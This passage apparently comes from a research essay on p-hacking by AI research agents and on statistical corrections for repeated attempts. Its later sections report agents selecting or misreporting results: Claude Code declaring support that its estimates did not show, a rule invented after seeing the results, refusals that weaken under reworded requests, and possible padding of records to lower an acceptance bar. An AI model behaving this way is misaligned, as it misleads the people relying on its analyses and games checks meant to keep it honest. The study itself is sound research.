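That answer assumes that the researcher could use the money for something else. In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, she never weighs the expense of another attempt and stops only when she succeeds or her resources run out. People may well behave like this with a grant they can't spend on anything else. A $50,000 grant would pay for 50 attempts at $1,000 each, and if the claim is false and the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 92% of the time. The charge then only limits the number of attempts, and the limit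 is higher for better-funded teams. A researcher without a grant may be unable to afford a $1,000 first attempt that is worth $1,250.

Differences in reward are harder to deal with. If each attempt is charged at $1,000, the researcher with the 10% hunch will make exactly one attempt only if a significant result is worth between $8,000 and about $14,900 to her. If it is worth $5,000, she won't test the claim at all, and if it is worth more than $20,000, she will keep paying for attempts until one succeeds. The value of a publication surely varies by more than that between a student who needs a first job and a professor with tenure, or between a minor journal and a famous one. A single charge for a whole field will therefore stop some people from doing honest work and leave others free to search indefinitely.

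Charging for every experiment would also make work that depends on trial and error too expensive. At $1,000 each, the 700 experiments Karpathy's agent ran would have cost $700,000. As with caps, it makes more sense to leave exploration free and charge only for attempts that count as evidence.

### The fees that conferences charge

Charges for research attempts are rare, and the nearest equivalents are fees for submitting papers. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee per submission for the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. IJCAI said that growing numbers of submissions were straining peer review and that it wanted to encourage quality over quantity. All the proceeds support reviewers.

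A paper is exempt from the fee if none of its authors appears on any other submission to the conference. An author with one paper may therefore pay nothing, but if she submits a second, both papers lose the exemption and the fees total $200. This resembles the stopping rule, in which the charge should allow a first attempt and discourage the next. But the fee can also apply to people who submit only once, because a student's single paper loses its exemption if her supervisor is an author of another submission.

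Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review*, objected that the conference should judge research on merit and not on "the ability to pay an entrance fee." He also found it odd to charge for reviewing when authors already have to review each other's work. He suggested that a community of AI researchers could use AI to help with the first round.

The fee is small compared with what a paper can be worth. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a $100 fee deters its author only if she values acceptance at less than $2,000. Some fees are even smaller, such as the €20 that the International Institute of Public Finance charged non-members to submit a paper to its August 2026 congress, according to its *Payment of Congress Paper Submission Fee*.

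Other AI conferences limit submissions without charging money. AAAI allows each author up to ten submissions to its 2027 conference. In 2027, ICLR allows each researcher only one paper on which none of the authors is qualified to review, so researchers who can't review need a qualified co-author on any others.

All of these rules apply to submissions, and a p-hacker doesn't submit anything until her search has succeeded. If she can search for free, and a significant result is sure to bring her $10,000, a submission fee would have to exceed $10,000 to deter her, while a charge on each attempt would only have to exceed $500 if each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. A submission fee may also make selective reporting worse, because a paper that reports no effect usually brings a smaller reward and is less likely to be worth the fee.

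An organisation can charge for attempts only if it can see them. One that controls access to the data could run each test on the researcher's behalf and bill her for it. It would still have to decide what counts as one attempt, because researchers would be tempted to present several as one. Viviano and colleagues warn of the opposite problem if the significance level depended on the number of tests in a study: companies might present one experiment as several to get a more lenient level. Instead of charging money, the organisation could give each researcher an error budget, an allowance of statistical risk that every test uses up.

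## Correcting for attempts

An error budget is one of several statistical corrections that raise the standard of proof as the number of attempts grows, without limiting how many attempts a researcher makes or how much she spends on them. The simplest of these corrections requires a single division.

### Dividing the significance level

The Bonferroni correction works for repeated attempts at one claim as well as for several claims. A researcher who makes 20 attempts tests each at 5% / 20 = 0.25%, and her chance of a false positive across all 20 is at most 5%, however much the attempts overlap. In the table, *z* works like the t-statistics above. The last column shows how much data a test needs for 80% power, relative to a single test at the 5% level.

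| Attempts | Level for each attempt | *z* needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.02 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.48 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.06 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4.56 | 3.7 |

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the data requirement by only a little over half, which is the core of the statisticians' case.

In the example of the 1,000 drugs, suppose researchers make 20 attempts at each drug with new patients each time. At the corrected level, 44 useless drugs pass, along with almost all of the 100 that work. The false discovery rate is 31%, compared with 85% without the correction and 36% for a single attempt at the 5% level. If the 20 attempts instead reanalyse the same patients and overlap so much that they amount to one, only 2 useless drugs pass, but 59 of the working ones fail. Bonferroni keeps a useless drug's chance of passing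 below 5% in both cases, but it is far stricter than necessary in the second.

To divide, a reader also has to know how many attempts there were. McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, an earlier version of the paper with the completion probability *g*, derive a threshold for readers who can't see the attempts. To hold the false positive rate in their model at 5%, the significance level has to be

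adjusted level = 0.05 × (1 − *g*) / (1 − 0.05*g*)

This is 5% divided by the average number of attempts the researcher makes on a false claim under the stricter level. She now makes more attempts because success takes longer.

| Completion probability *g* | *z* needed | Attempts on a false claim at the 5% level | Attempts at the adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
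| 0.99 | 3.5 | 17 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 20 | 950 |

Researchers can respond to a stricter significance level by searching for longer. This hardly matters for human researchers with a completion probability of 0.8, but it matters greatly for searchers at 0.999, who average 20 attempts at the 5% level. If an editor divided 5% by 20 to correct for those attempts, the searchers would make more of them, and the false positive rate would fall only from 98% to 71%. A 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to replace the 5% level with 0.5% suits a completion probability of 0.9, but at 0.99 it would leave a false positive rate of 33%.

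McCloskey and Michaillat prove that their threshold still holds when attempts overlap, as when a researcher keeps adding data to one sample or tries several regressions, provided that the results are independent or positively correlated. They think the threshold suits exploratory work better than preregistration does. Its drawback is that it applies equally to researchers who make only one attempt. At *z* = 4.0, a test that had 80% power at the 5% level will detect a true effect 11% of the time. The threshold also depends on *g*, and the estimate of 0.8 comes from studies done by humans, not agents.

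### Repeating the search on null data

Researchers who can rerun the search can correct for attempts without guessing *g* or measuring the overlap. They run the same search on data with no effect in it and see how often it finds a result at least as good as the original.

*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for teaching about p-hacking and testing whether agents do it, automates this correction. It searches a dataset for the most significant specification, then repeatedly shuffles the data to remove any real effect and runs the same search on each shuffled dataset. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which the search found a result at least as significant as the original.

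The package's main example uses data that track the same units over time and were built to contain no effect. The search covered 1,000 of 25,920 defensible specifications, and the best had p = 0.001. In 200 reruns on null data, the search matched or beat that result 63.7% of the time. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.637, which is not significant.

The size of that correction is a little surprising. If 1,000 independent specifications each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching p = 0.001, at least one would do so 63% of the time. Specifications on one dataset overlap, so the figure should have been much lower. The likely explanation is that many of the p-values were too small to begin with, since 60% of the significant specifications used standard errors that don't account for the correlation between repeated observations of the same unit. The reruns corrected for both the overlap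 and the bad standard errors without anyone having to diagnose either.

A rerun must also copy the original search's stopping rule. One of the package's searches changes one choice at a time and stops as soon as it reaches p < 0.05. On null data, it found a false positive 64% of the time, after trying about 25 specifications.

The package's own test of the correction used only ten null datasets, too few to show that the error rate is 5%. The best uncorrected p-value was significant in eight of them, and the corrected p-value was significant in one. After the developers added a real effect to the data, the corrected p-value was significant nine times out of ten, so the correction kept some power.

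Rerunning an agent costs more than rerunning a script, because the agent reacts to what it finds, so each null dataset needs a fresh run. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 200 reruns would cost $336 and couldn't establish a corrected p-value much below 0.5%. When the data don't come from an experiment, shuffling removes every link between the treatment and the outcome, including links that come from some third factor, so the reruns can show only that a result was not luck, not that the treatment caused it.

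*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes a more general argument for such negative controls, which are tests run where the effect is known to be absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa measure the strength of a result by how much more often it would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. In their illustration, a generative system produces a convincing output 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 45. But if a researcher picks the best of 20 independent analyses, a convincing output appears 33% of the time when the claim is false, and the ratio falls to 2.7. A control that tests only the generator would measure the 2%, so the control has to cover the whole analysis, including the researcher's choice of what to report, to measure the 33%.

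A clean control is sometimes impossible to build, because removing the effect also changes the surface features that people use to judge the output. A control can also contain clues that make false results look good. And the measured rate applies only to the kind of data the control used, so a control on familiar data provides little evidence about a new population.

### Placing a result among the other possible analyses

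Miao and colleagues propose a different comparison, which keeps the real data and varies the analysis. Their m-value is the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In its two-sided form it is

m-value = 2 × the share of analyses at least as extreme in the same direction

A p-value compares the reported result with what the same analysis would give on other data. The m-value instead compares it with what other analyses would give on the same data. A small p-value counts as evidence for an effect, but a small m-value is a warning that the reported analysis was unusual.

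Until recently, nobody could calculate an m-value, because researchers rarely record the analyses they discard. Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate the comparison group, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes descriptions of researchers who favour the claim, oppose it or have no view, and several agents play each role. The system logs every specification they fit, and AI reviewers remove those with major errors. When the agents tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications passed review, and the procedure cost about $100.

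The middle 95% of specifications had *z* values from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same surveys could support a strongly negative effect or a clearly positive one. The range of estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, which covers only sampling uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues placed 897 analyses by human research teams within this distribution. If the teams had chosen their analyses as the agents did, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues read this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but the teams may also have preferred different methods from the agents, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that never appeared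 in the agents' set.

The m-value is best at detecting a search for the most extreme result. If someone draws 100 typical analyses and reports the most extreme in one direction, the m-value will be about 0.02 on average. It may miss a search that stops at the first significant result. In the immigration data, for example, 71% of the specifications gave a negative estimate, but a positive result with *z* = 2.5 would not be flagged because it lies inside the middle 95% of results.

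A large m-value also does not make a claim true. If a chance pattern runs through the whole dataset, most analyses will find it, and the false result will look typical. An unusual analysis can also be the right one if most analysts make the same mistake. The m-value depends on which agents, roles and prompts produced the comparison group. However, when a different company's agent produced a second comparison group, the two groups agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. The m-value is a good way to find out how much a conclusion depends on the analyst, but it does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate.

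### Spending an error budget

Reruns and m-values are both ways to assess a finished result, but an agent has to decide during the search whether to accept one result before going on to the next. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) points out that the classical corrections assume a complete batch of tests and don't cover an analyst who sees a result and decides to run one more test.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, handles tests one at a time. The analyst stakes part of her error budget on each test. In the version that Abuah built into Tacet, a programming tool that charges for statistical claims, the numbers in one example work like this:

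1. The budget starts at 0.025, and each test stakes half of what is left.
2. A claim passes if its p-value is no larger than the stake.
3. The analyst loses the stake either way, but a claim that passes earns back 0.025.

Suppose she has two claims, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.014. If she tests the stronger one first, it passes at a stake of 0.0125. The budget is then 0.0375, the next stake is 0.01875, and the second claim passes too. If she tests the weaker claim first, it fails at 0.0125 and leaves her with a stake of 0.00625. The stronger claim still passes, but she gets one discovery from the same evidence instead of two.

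Newer versions use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were false. Suppose an agent compares a new version of a program with the old one on fresh tasks, ignoring ties. If the new version were no better, it would win half the time. The gambler bets half her money on the new version in each task, so a win multiplies her balance by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Eight wins in a row turn $1 into $25.63.

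Suppose a researcher starts with $1 and bets on her claim before each task, at odds that give her no expected profit if the claim is false. If it is false, her expected total never exceeds $1, and the chance that her total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check the results after every task and stop whenever she likes, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

That protects one claim. For a series of claims, a rule called e-LOND, published by Xu and Ramdas in 2024, divides a target false discovery rate into shares, one for each test, that add up to no more than the whole:

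e-value needed = 1 / [target rate × share × (discoveries so far + 1)]

Take a target of 5% and ten candidates with equal shares of one tenth. The e-values below are invented.

| Candidate | Discoveries so far | e-value needed | e-value found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 12 | Reject |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 260 | Accept |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 110 | Accept |
| 4 | 2 | 67 | 0.4 | Reject |
| 5 | 2 | 67 | 70 | Accept |

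The rule can allow more risk after each discovery because a single false discovery then makes up a smaller fraction of the list. A false candidate's chance of passing is at most the target rate × its share × (discoveries so far + 1). If it passes, it makes up at most 1 / (discoveries so far + 1) of the final list. The product of these two limits is the target rate × its share, so each false candidate adds at most that much to the expected false discovery rate.

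The first discovery is hard to make. In the betting example, it takes 14 straight wins with ten candidates and 23 with 500 candidates and equal shares.

### What control costs

*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) applies e-LOND to the step in an agent's loop where it decides whether to keep a change. A bad decision there does more harm than one false claim in a report, because the agent builds its next proposals on it. Guo's system freezes each candidate before opening the test data. The candidate must beat the current version in every environment the researcher named in advance, such as the development data and a separate audit set. The system calculates an e-value for each environment and uses the smallest.

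Guo simulated what happens when each of these tests is valid by itself but nobody corrects for the number of candidates. With no real improvements to find, the probability of at least one false adoption by the 500th candidate was 0.999. If the tests were independent, a false-adoption risk of 1.4% per candidate would produce that probability.

In Guo's main simulation, a search of 20 steps, correcting for repeated attempts did more harm than good. An uncorrected comparison of average scores in the two environments adopted 87% of the real improvements it tested, and 3.4% of its adoptions were false. Three versions with e-LOND made no false adoptions in 5,000 runs but adopted only 19–25% of the real improvements. The uncorrected search also finished with a better model, which scored 0.705 in the audit environment, compared with 0.641 to 0.657 for the corrected searches.

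Some of the loss comes from the choice of spending rule. Guo tested four rules on the same 500 candidates, of which 5% were real improvements. E-LOND found 62% of the real improvements, and two newer rules, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, found 89%. A rule that guards against even one false adoption found 42%. Fewer than 0.1% of adoptions were false under each rule, so the two newer rules found many more improvements with almost no extra error.

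Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, report a better trade-off for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. When an agent kept every change that scored higher on a validation set, 46% of the changes it accepted gave no improvement or made it worse. An error budget based on e-LORD reduced this to 2.8%, and the agents also improved more by the end, by 24.8 percentage points on average. In this method, a language model reviews each proposed change beforehand and decides how much of the error budget to allot to it, so promising changes face a lower threshold.

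Their system also tolerates small losses and reuses validation examples, neither of which Guo's basic scheme allows. To make up for the reuse, it requires more evidence from examples it has already used. The researchers have to choose the size of this adjustment, and the guarantee holds only if it is at least as large as the real bias.

The same methods are useful for auditing AI systems. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as drawing orange cats at least 40% of the time when someone asks for a cat in a kitchen. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. Retesting each pattern on new outputs and applying an e-value correction brought that share down to about the 10% target, but also discarded 36% of the true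 discoveries on average. They then developed a method that adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested and recovers some of the lost discoveries. Auditors have an advantage over most scientists because they can always generate more data from the model.

### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee about false discoveries applies to a specific error rate, which may not be the one a reader has in mind. Tacet controls the average number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the average number of all discoveries and a constant. If half of all searches report one false claim and the other half report 99 true ones, this rate is about 1% with a constant of 1. But a reader who picks a search at random has a 50% chance of picking one whose claims are all false. E-LOND controls a stricter rate, the average proportion of a search's discoveries that are false, which would be 50% here.

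The number of claims that survive can also depend on the order in which they are tested. Abuah applied alpha-investing to SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard for AI coding systems whose ranking of 134 entries implies 8,911 claims that one system beats another. The method supported none of these claims in either of two orders fixed without looking at the results, because ten failures in a row shrink the stake to about 0.00001. It supported several hundred in some random orders. Trying many orders and reporting only the best would therefore be a form of p-hacking.

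All of these methods take the test results as given. Abuah compares a trial that reports on patients over 65 with one that reports on patients who responded to the treatment. The two p-values could be identical, but the second group was chosen by looking at the outcomes. Tacet tracks which data a program read to choose its sample, and blocks the more lenient tests on samples chosen by outcome. It doesn't recalculate the p-value, so a claim can pass even if the selection made its p-value too small.

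Guo measured how much such mistakes matter for e-values. In one simulation, a useless candidate passed a threshold of 20 0.05% of the time if the system froze it before opening the test data. When the system used those data both to choose the best of 64 variants and to judge the winner, the rate rose to 3.8%. Using fresh data for the final test lowered it to 0.06%. Treating closely related observations as independent had a much larger effect. A false candidate then passed 73% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the system combined each related group into one observation.

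A correction can also be valid but applied to the wrong question. When Guo's search applied e-LOND to the development data alone, the guarantee held for improvement on those data. But 62% of the adopted changes failed to improve performance in both environments, almost exactly the same share as with no correction.

### Moving the correction inside the loop

Gençay built a correction into the search for trading strategies, so that the agent's own record of attempts sets the standard for the next one. The score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. To count as a discovery, a strategy must beat the best score that luck alone would be expected to produce:

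bar = spread of the scores so far × a factor for the luckiest of *N* attempts

The factor is about 2.1 after 30 attempts and 2.5 after 100. A strategy that passes the threshold must pass it again once the record is complete. If none does, the reported result is that no strategy could be certified.

Gençay ran 53 searches with two language models, most of them about 100 attempts long. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with it reported no discovery. On later market data, the confidence interval for every selected strategy included zero, including the one that passed the bar.

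Mediocre attempts can lower this bar because the spread is an average. Any threshold based on a search's own results could have the same weakness. Suppose an agent has made 30 attempts and adds 30 near-copies that all score exactly the average. Doubling the number of attempts raises the factor for luck by 13%, but the spread falls by 30%, so the bar drops by about 21%. An agent with one promising strategy could get it accepted by adding mediocre attempts to the record.

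Gençay tested two defences by inserting 30 mediocre near-duplicates into 12 recorded searches. Without a defence, the bar fell by a median of 0.18 on the Sharpe scale. The first defence, which sets a minimum for the spread in advance based on earlier searches, cut the fall to 0.05. The second never lets the bar fall, but it leaves a milder temptation for an agent that already has a candidate to protect, which is to try dull ideas because a bold new one can raise the bar permanently.

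Gençay advises against counting only the effective number of attempts during the search, even though near-copies add little to it, because padding would then lower the count as well as the spread. There is only a hint that agents exploit the weakness unprompted. When GPT-4.1 was shown a bar that could fall, 69% of its attempts were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it was shown only the scores and 64% when the bar could not fall. Each figure comes from three searches, so the differences may well be due to chance.

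The bar can also determine when to stop a search. Gençay tried a rule that stops once the bar has stayed at or above the best score for three attempts in a row. It ended every search after 8 or 9 attempts, at a cost of about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and the strategies did about as well on later data as those from full-length searches. A budget modelled on alpha-investing never stopped a search early. In each search, the budget increased as a reward for a strategy that passed at first but failed the final check, and the increase was enough to keep the search going to its limit.

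These results are better evidence about false discoveries than about missed ones. Gençay interprets the single certified strategy, which had the strongest record in the original data, as a sign that the bar separates good candidates from bad. One case is weak evidence for that, and a program that rejected everything would have produced almost the same results. The intervals on later data were also wide enough that a modest real advantage could have gone undetected. Gençay didn't plant a profitable strategy in the data, so the study can't measure how often one would fail to clear the bar.

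## Whether agents use spare attempts to reach a wanted result

Gençay's threshold has to rise with the number of attempts because the search keeps its best strategy and discards the rest. An agent could instead run 100 specifications and report the one it planned at the start, in which case the other 99 would do no harm. Much of the disagreement over large iteration budgets is about whether agents report the planned result or the best one, and whether they choose the best one more often when they have attempts to spare.

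Suppose that a share *s* of agents report the most significant of *k* independent attempts, and the rest report an analysis that they chose without regard to its result. On null data, with a 5% significance level,

false positive rate = (1 − *s*) × 5% + *s* × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

If no agent selects, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many attempts the budget allows. If half of them do, ten attempts each raise it to 23%. But the rate would also be 23% if every agent selected and the ten attempts overlapped enough to be equivalent to five independent ones. A false positive rate measured at a single budget is therefore not enough to determine how often agents select.

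### How much results vary when nobody wants a particular one

An agent can select a wanted result only if it has more than one result to choose from. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes what 150 agents found in the trading data while each worked alone. The agents had identical instructions and no assigned beliefs. Each agent answered six questions about whether some feature of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024.

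One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents who measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, and the 60 who counted shares found that it fell by about 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of the fund roughly doubled over the period. Another question was about the quoted spread, which the instructions defined exactly, as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other. The instructions defined price impact, or how far trades move prices, more loosely, and the middle half of those estimates ran from −13.2% to −2.9% a year.

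Agents that chose the same measure of volume agreed closely, and all 150 fitted some kind of straight-line trend. The 150 agents therefore produced about two distinct answers to this question, which fits the earlier evidence that attempts on the same data overlap. The choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 running its Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation.

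None of these agents was trying to reach a particular result, but a person could still use them to get one. Somebody who wanted a finding that trading volume had fallen would need to run 2.5 agents on average to get it. At the median price of $3.17 for a first analysis, that would cost about $8.

The agents were also easily influenced. After reading written reviews from other AI systems, 42% of them changed a measure, but their estimates did not move any closer together. Each agent then read the five top-rated reports, and 91% switched their measure of volume, with many switching in each direction between dollars and shares. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding. If examples can influence agents this easily, an opinion in their instructions might too.

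### Agents with an assigned belief

Miao and colleagues tested this on four questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a ratio of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents running Sonnet 4.6 received a short paragraph stating one belief, and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to p-hack or reach a particular conclusion.

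Among 42 human teams that had earlier analysed the same surveys, those with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and those with pro-immigration views tended to find the reverse. For each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points. Belief had a slightly weaker effect on the agents' estimates, which differed by 2.0 points between the two groups, or 72% of the human gap. It had a far stronger effect on how significant their results looked: the gap in test statistics was 5.7, about nine times the 0.6 among the human teams.

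In the first of the ten rounds, the two groups' specifications gave nearly the same average result on all four questions. The averages separated over the later rounds, and the gap widened further when each agent chose one of its 100 specifications to report.

Ordinary analytic choices account for most of the drift on immigration. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, or as a flow, the number arriving each year. Specifications that used flows had about five times the odds of a positive result, and those that used stocks had about a ninth of the odds. Pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using flows. The notes of two agents with opposite beliefs show how such choices arose. Both agents got almost the same negative estimates from a simple regression, and both responded in ways a referee could defend. The anti-immigration agent recorded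 the estimates as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and planned a model that would remove those differences.

Miao and colleagues also made null data by shuffling the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The two groups' results still differed by 0.8 percentage points, 40% of the gap on the real data. Both groups analysed the same shuffled dataset, so their choices must have caused the gap. It persisted when the researchers fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance, and when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

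The design can't establish that a larger budget widened the gap, although it looks that way. Before every round, the instructions told the agent to recall its perspective on the question, so an agent in its tenth round had received ten reminders as well as 90 earlier results. The round-by-round averages also cover everything the agents tried. An agent stopped after one round would still have had ten results to choose from and might have reported a biased one.

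A second experiment on the same question found that stating a belief in the instructions had almost no effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions and 20 times each with instructions that first stated a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but chance could easily explain both changes.

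The belief led Claude Code to include more countries and Codex to build more elaborate models, but neither moved towards the choices that had shifted the human teams' results.

The findings most likely differ because the agents worked in a different order. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a plan before running any analysis, and told them to follow it and not to tune the results. The agents in the ten-round experiment revised their approach after each set of results and then picked a single winner. If this explanation is right, a belief biases results through iteration, as the argument about budgets predicts, and a plan made in advance prevents most of that bias. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models, compared one belief with none instead of comparing two opposed beliefs, and averaged all of an agent's estimates instead of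 looking at the one it preferred. The averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the averages in the ten-round experiment also diverged.

A larger experiment falls between the two. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected 4,946 runs from agents built on four language models. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers specified in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate. Agents told that the hypothesis was plausible supported it only modestly more often than agents told that it was implausible.

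### Agents told to find support

Explicit instructions had a much larger effect in that experiment. Two further groups of agents had instructions to look for evidence supporting the hypothesis, with one set worded more forcefully than the other. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical agents and the most strongly instructed ones by 34 percentage points on television news and by 66 on programming. The programming data came from a randomised trial, so analysts can evidently reach very different conclusions even from randomised data. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap depends on the strength of the underlying effect.

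Another AI system audited each run and rejected more than half of those from agents told to find support, compared with 21–23% of the other runs. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Agents don't always follow such instructions. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which coding agents reanalysed the data behind four published null results. The agents refused an open request to produce a significant result, but other framings of the request weakened that refusal. Summarising the evidence from that paper and the 4,946 runs, Miao and colleagues report that ordinary instructions and hints about the expected direction moved the estimates only modestly. An agent's refusal therefore offers some protection against careless users, but less against those determined enough to reword the request.

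Alizadeh and colleagues also tested an instruction to favour results that agreed with the hypothesis, which predicts negative estimates. They recorded every estimate and each agent's written conclusion, so they could see which of the two changed.

| Agent and instructions | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 19% | 2 of 20 |
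| Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | 26% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to favour the hypothesis | 25% | 5 of 20 |

With neutral instructions, both agents supported the hypothesis less often than they would have by picking one of their estimates at random and reporting what it showed. Claude Code supported it in 10% of its runs, whereas a random pick from its estimates would have supported it 19% of the time. With the instruction, Claude Code's conclusions were largely unrelated to its estimates, while Codex supported the hypothesis about as often as a random pick would have.

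Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the instruction, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule concluded in favour. But missing rules can't be the full explanation, because 18 runs concluded in favour overall, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Some of the rules were presumably easier to satisfy. One run introduced a rule only after it had its results, and declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction.

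People's conclusions also depend on more than their estimates. Among 73 human teams that studied the same question, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. Nobody gave those teams an instruction like the one Claude Code got, so we don't know whether they would have resisted it better.

### What the size of the budget adds

These experiments varied the instructions but not the budget. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications from every agent, Bertran and colleagues stopped each run after 250 messages or an hour, and Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how many models to fit, which allows a rough comparison between agents that fitted different numbers. With neutral instructions, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run and Codex fitted 18, yet Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 runs and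 Codex in 3.

With 53 models per run, 19% of which gave significantly negative estimates, Claude Code typically had about ten results it could have presented as support for the hypothesis. Yet in 18 of 20 runs it concluded that the evidence did not support the hypothesis. This is the best evidence that spare attempts do little harm in themselves, although it comes from 20 runs of one agent on one question, with a plan written beforehand.

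An agent can also change its conclusion with few or no extra attempts. When Claude Code was instructed to favour the hypothesis, its conclusions changed but its estimates barely moved, so it didn't need a long search. One run treated an estimate with p = 0.10 as support, which an agent limited to one attempt could also do. A cap on attempts would not prevent this, but a decision rule that somebody else sets and checks might.

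A large budget seems to matter most when the agent must come back with a finding. The long searches that Gunsilius and colleagues recorded began with a request for one compelling finding. Nobody told the agents to cheat, but the request gave them no obvious way to answer that there was nothing to find. Many users probably phrase their requests similarly. In the ten-round experiment on real surveys, each agent also had to name a single headline result. With 20 specifications, the agents might have had less to choose from, and the opposing groups might have ended up closer together.

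Users can also add attempts by starting more runs. Suppose that 10% of runs with neutral instructions support a hypothesis, as in Claude Code's case. A user who starts 20 separate runs has an 88% chance of getting at least one favourable result to keep, even though every agent behaves properly and has no information about the other 19. Training agents to resist pressure would reduce selection within a session, but it can't stop a person from selecting between sessions.

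Detailed specifications reduced both kinds of selection in one test. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team that had studied the referees, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so a user would have gained little by running more agents.

### An experiment with four budgets

A direct test would give the same agents null data and budgets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, then compare their false positive rates. The ten-round experiment with zero-effect treatments found rates of 7.5% for first analyses and 11.1% after ten rounds, but only for a narrow kind of search. The table shows the false positive rates that the formula predicts. The last column assumes that every agent selects, but that the attempts overlap enough to make their effective number the square root of the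 actual number.

| Budget | No agent selects | Half select | All select | All select, attempts overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 52% | 99% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 53% | 100% | 80% |

Restraint caps the rate, while overlap of this kind only slows its rise. The two would be hard to tell apart with a budget of 10 attempts but easy with 1,000. Real overlap might also cap the rate if the agent runs out of specifications that differ much from those it has tried.

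A log of every attempt would separate the two more reliably. On null data, the researchers could calculate how often an agent would report a significant result if it picked one of its own specifications at random, and how often if it always picked the most significant. The agent's actual rate should fall somewhere between these, and its position measures how strongly it selects:

strength of selection = (actual rate − random rate) / (best-pick rate − random rate)

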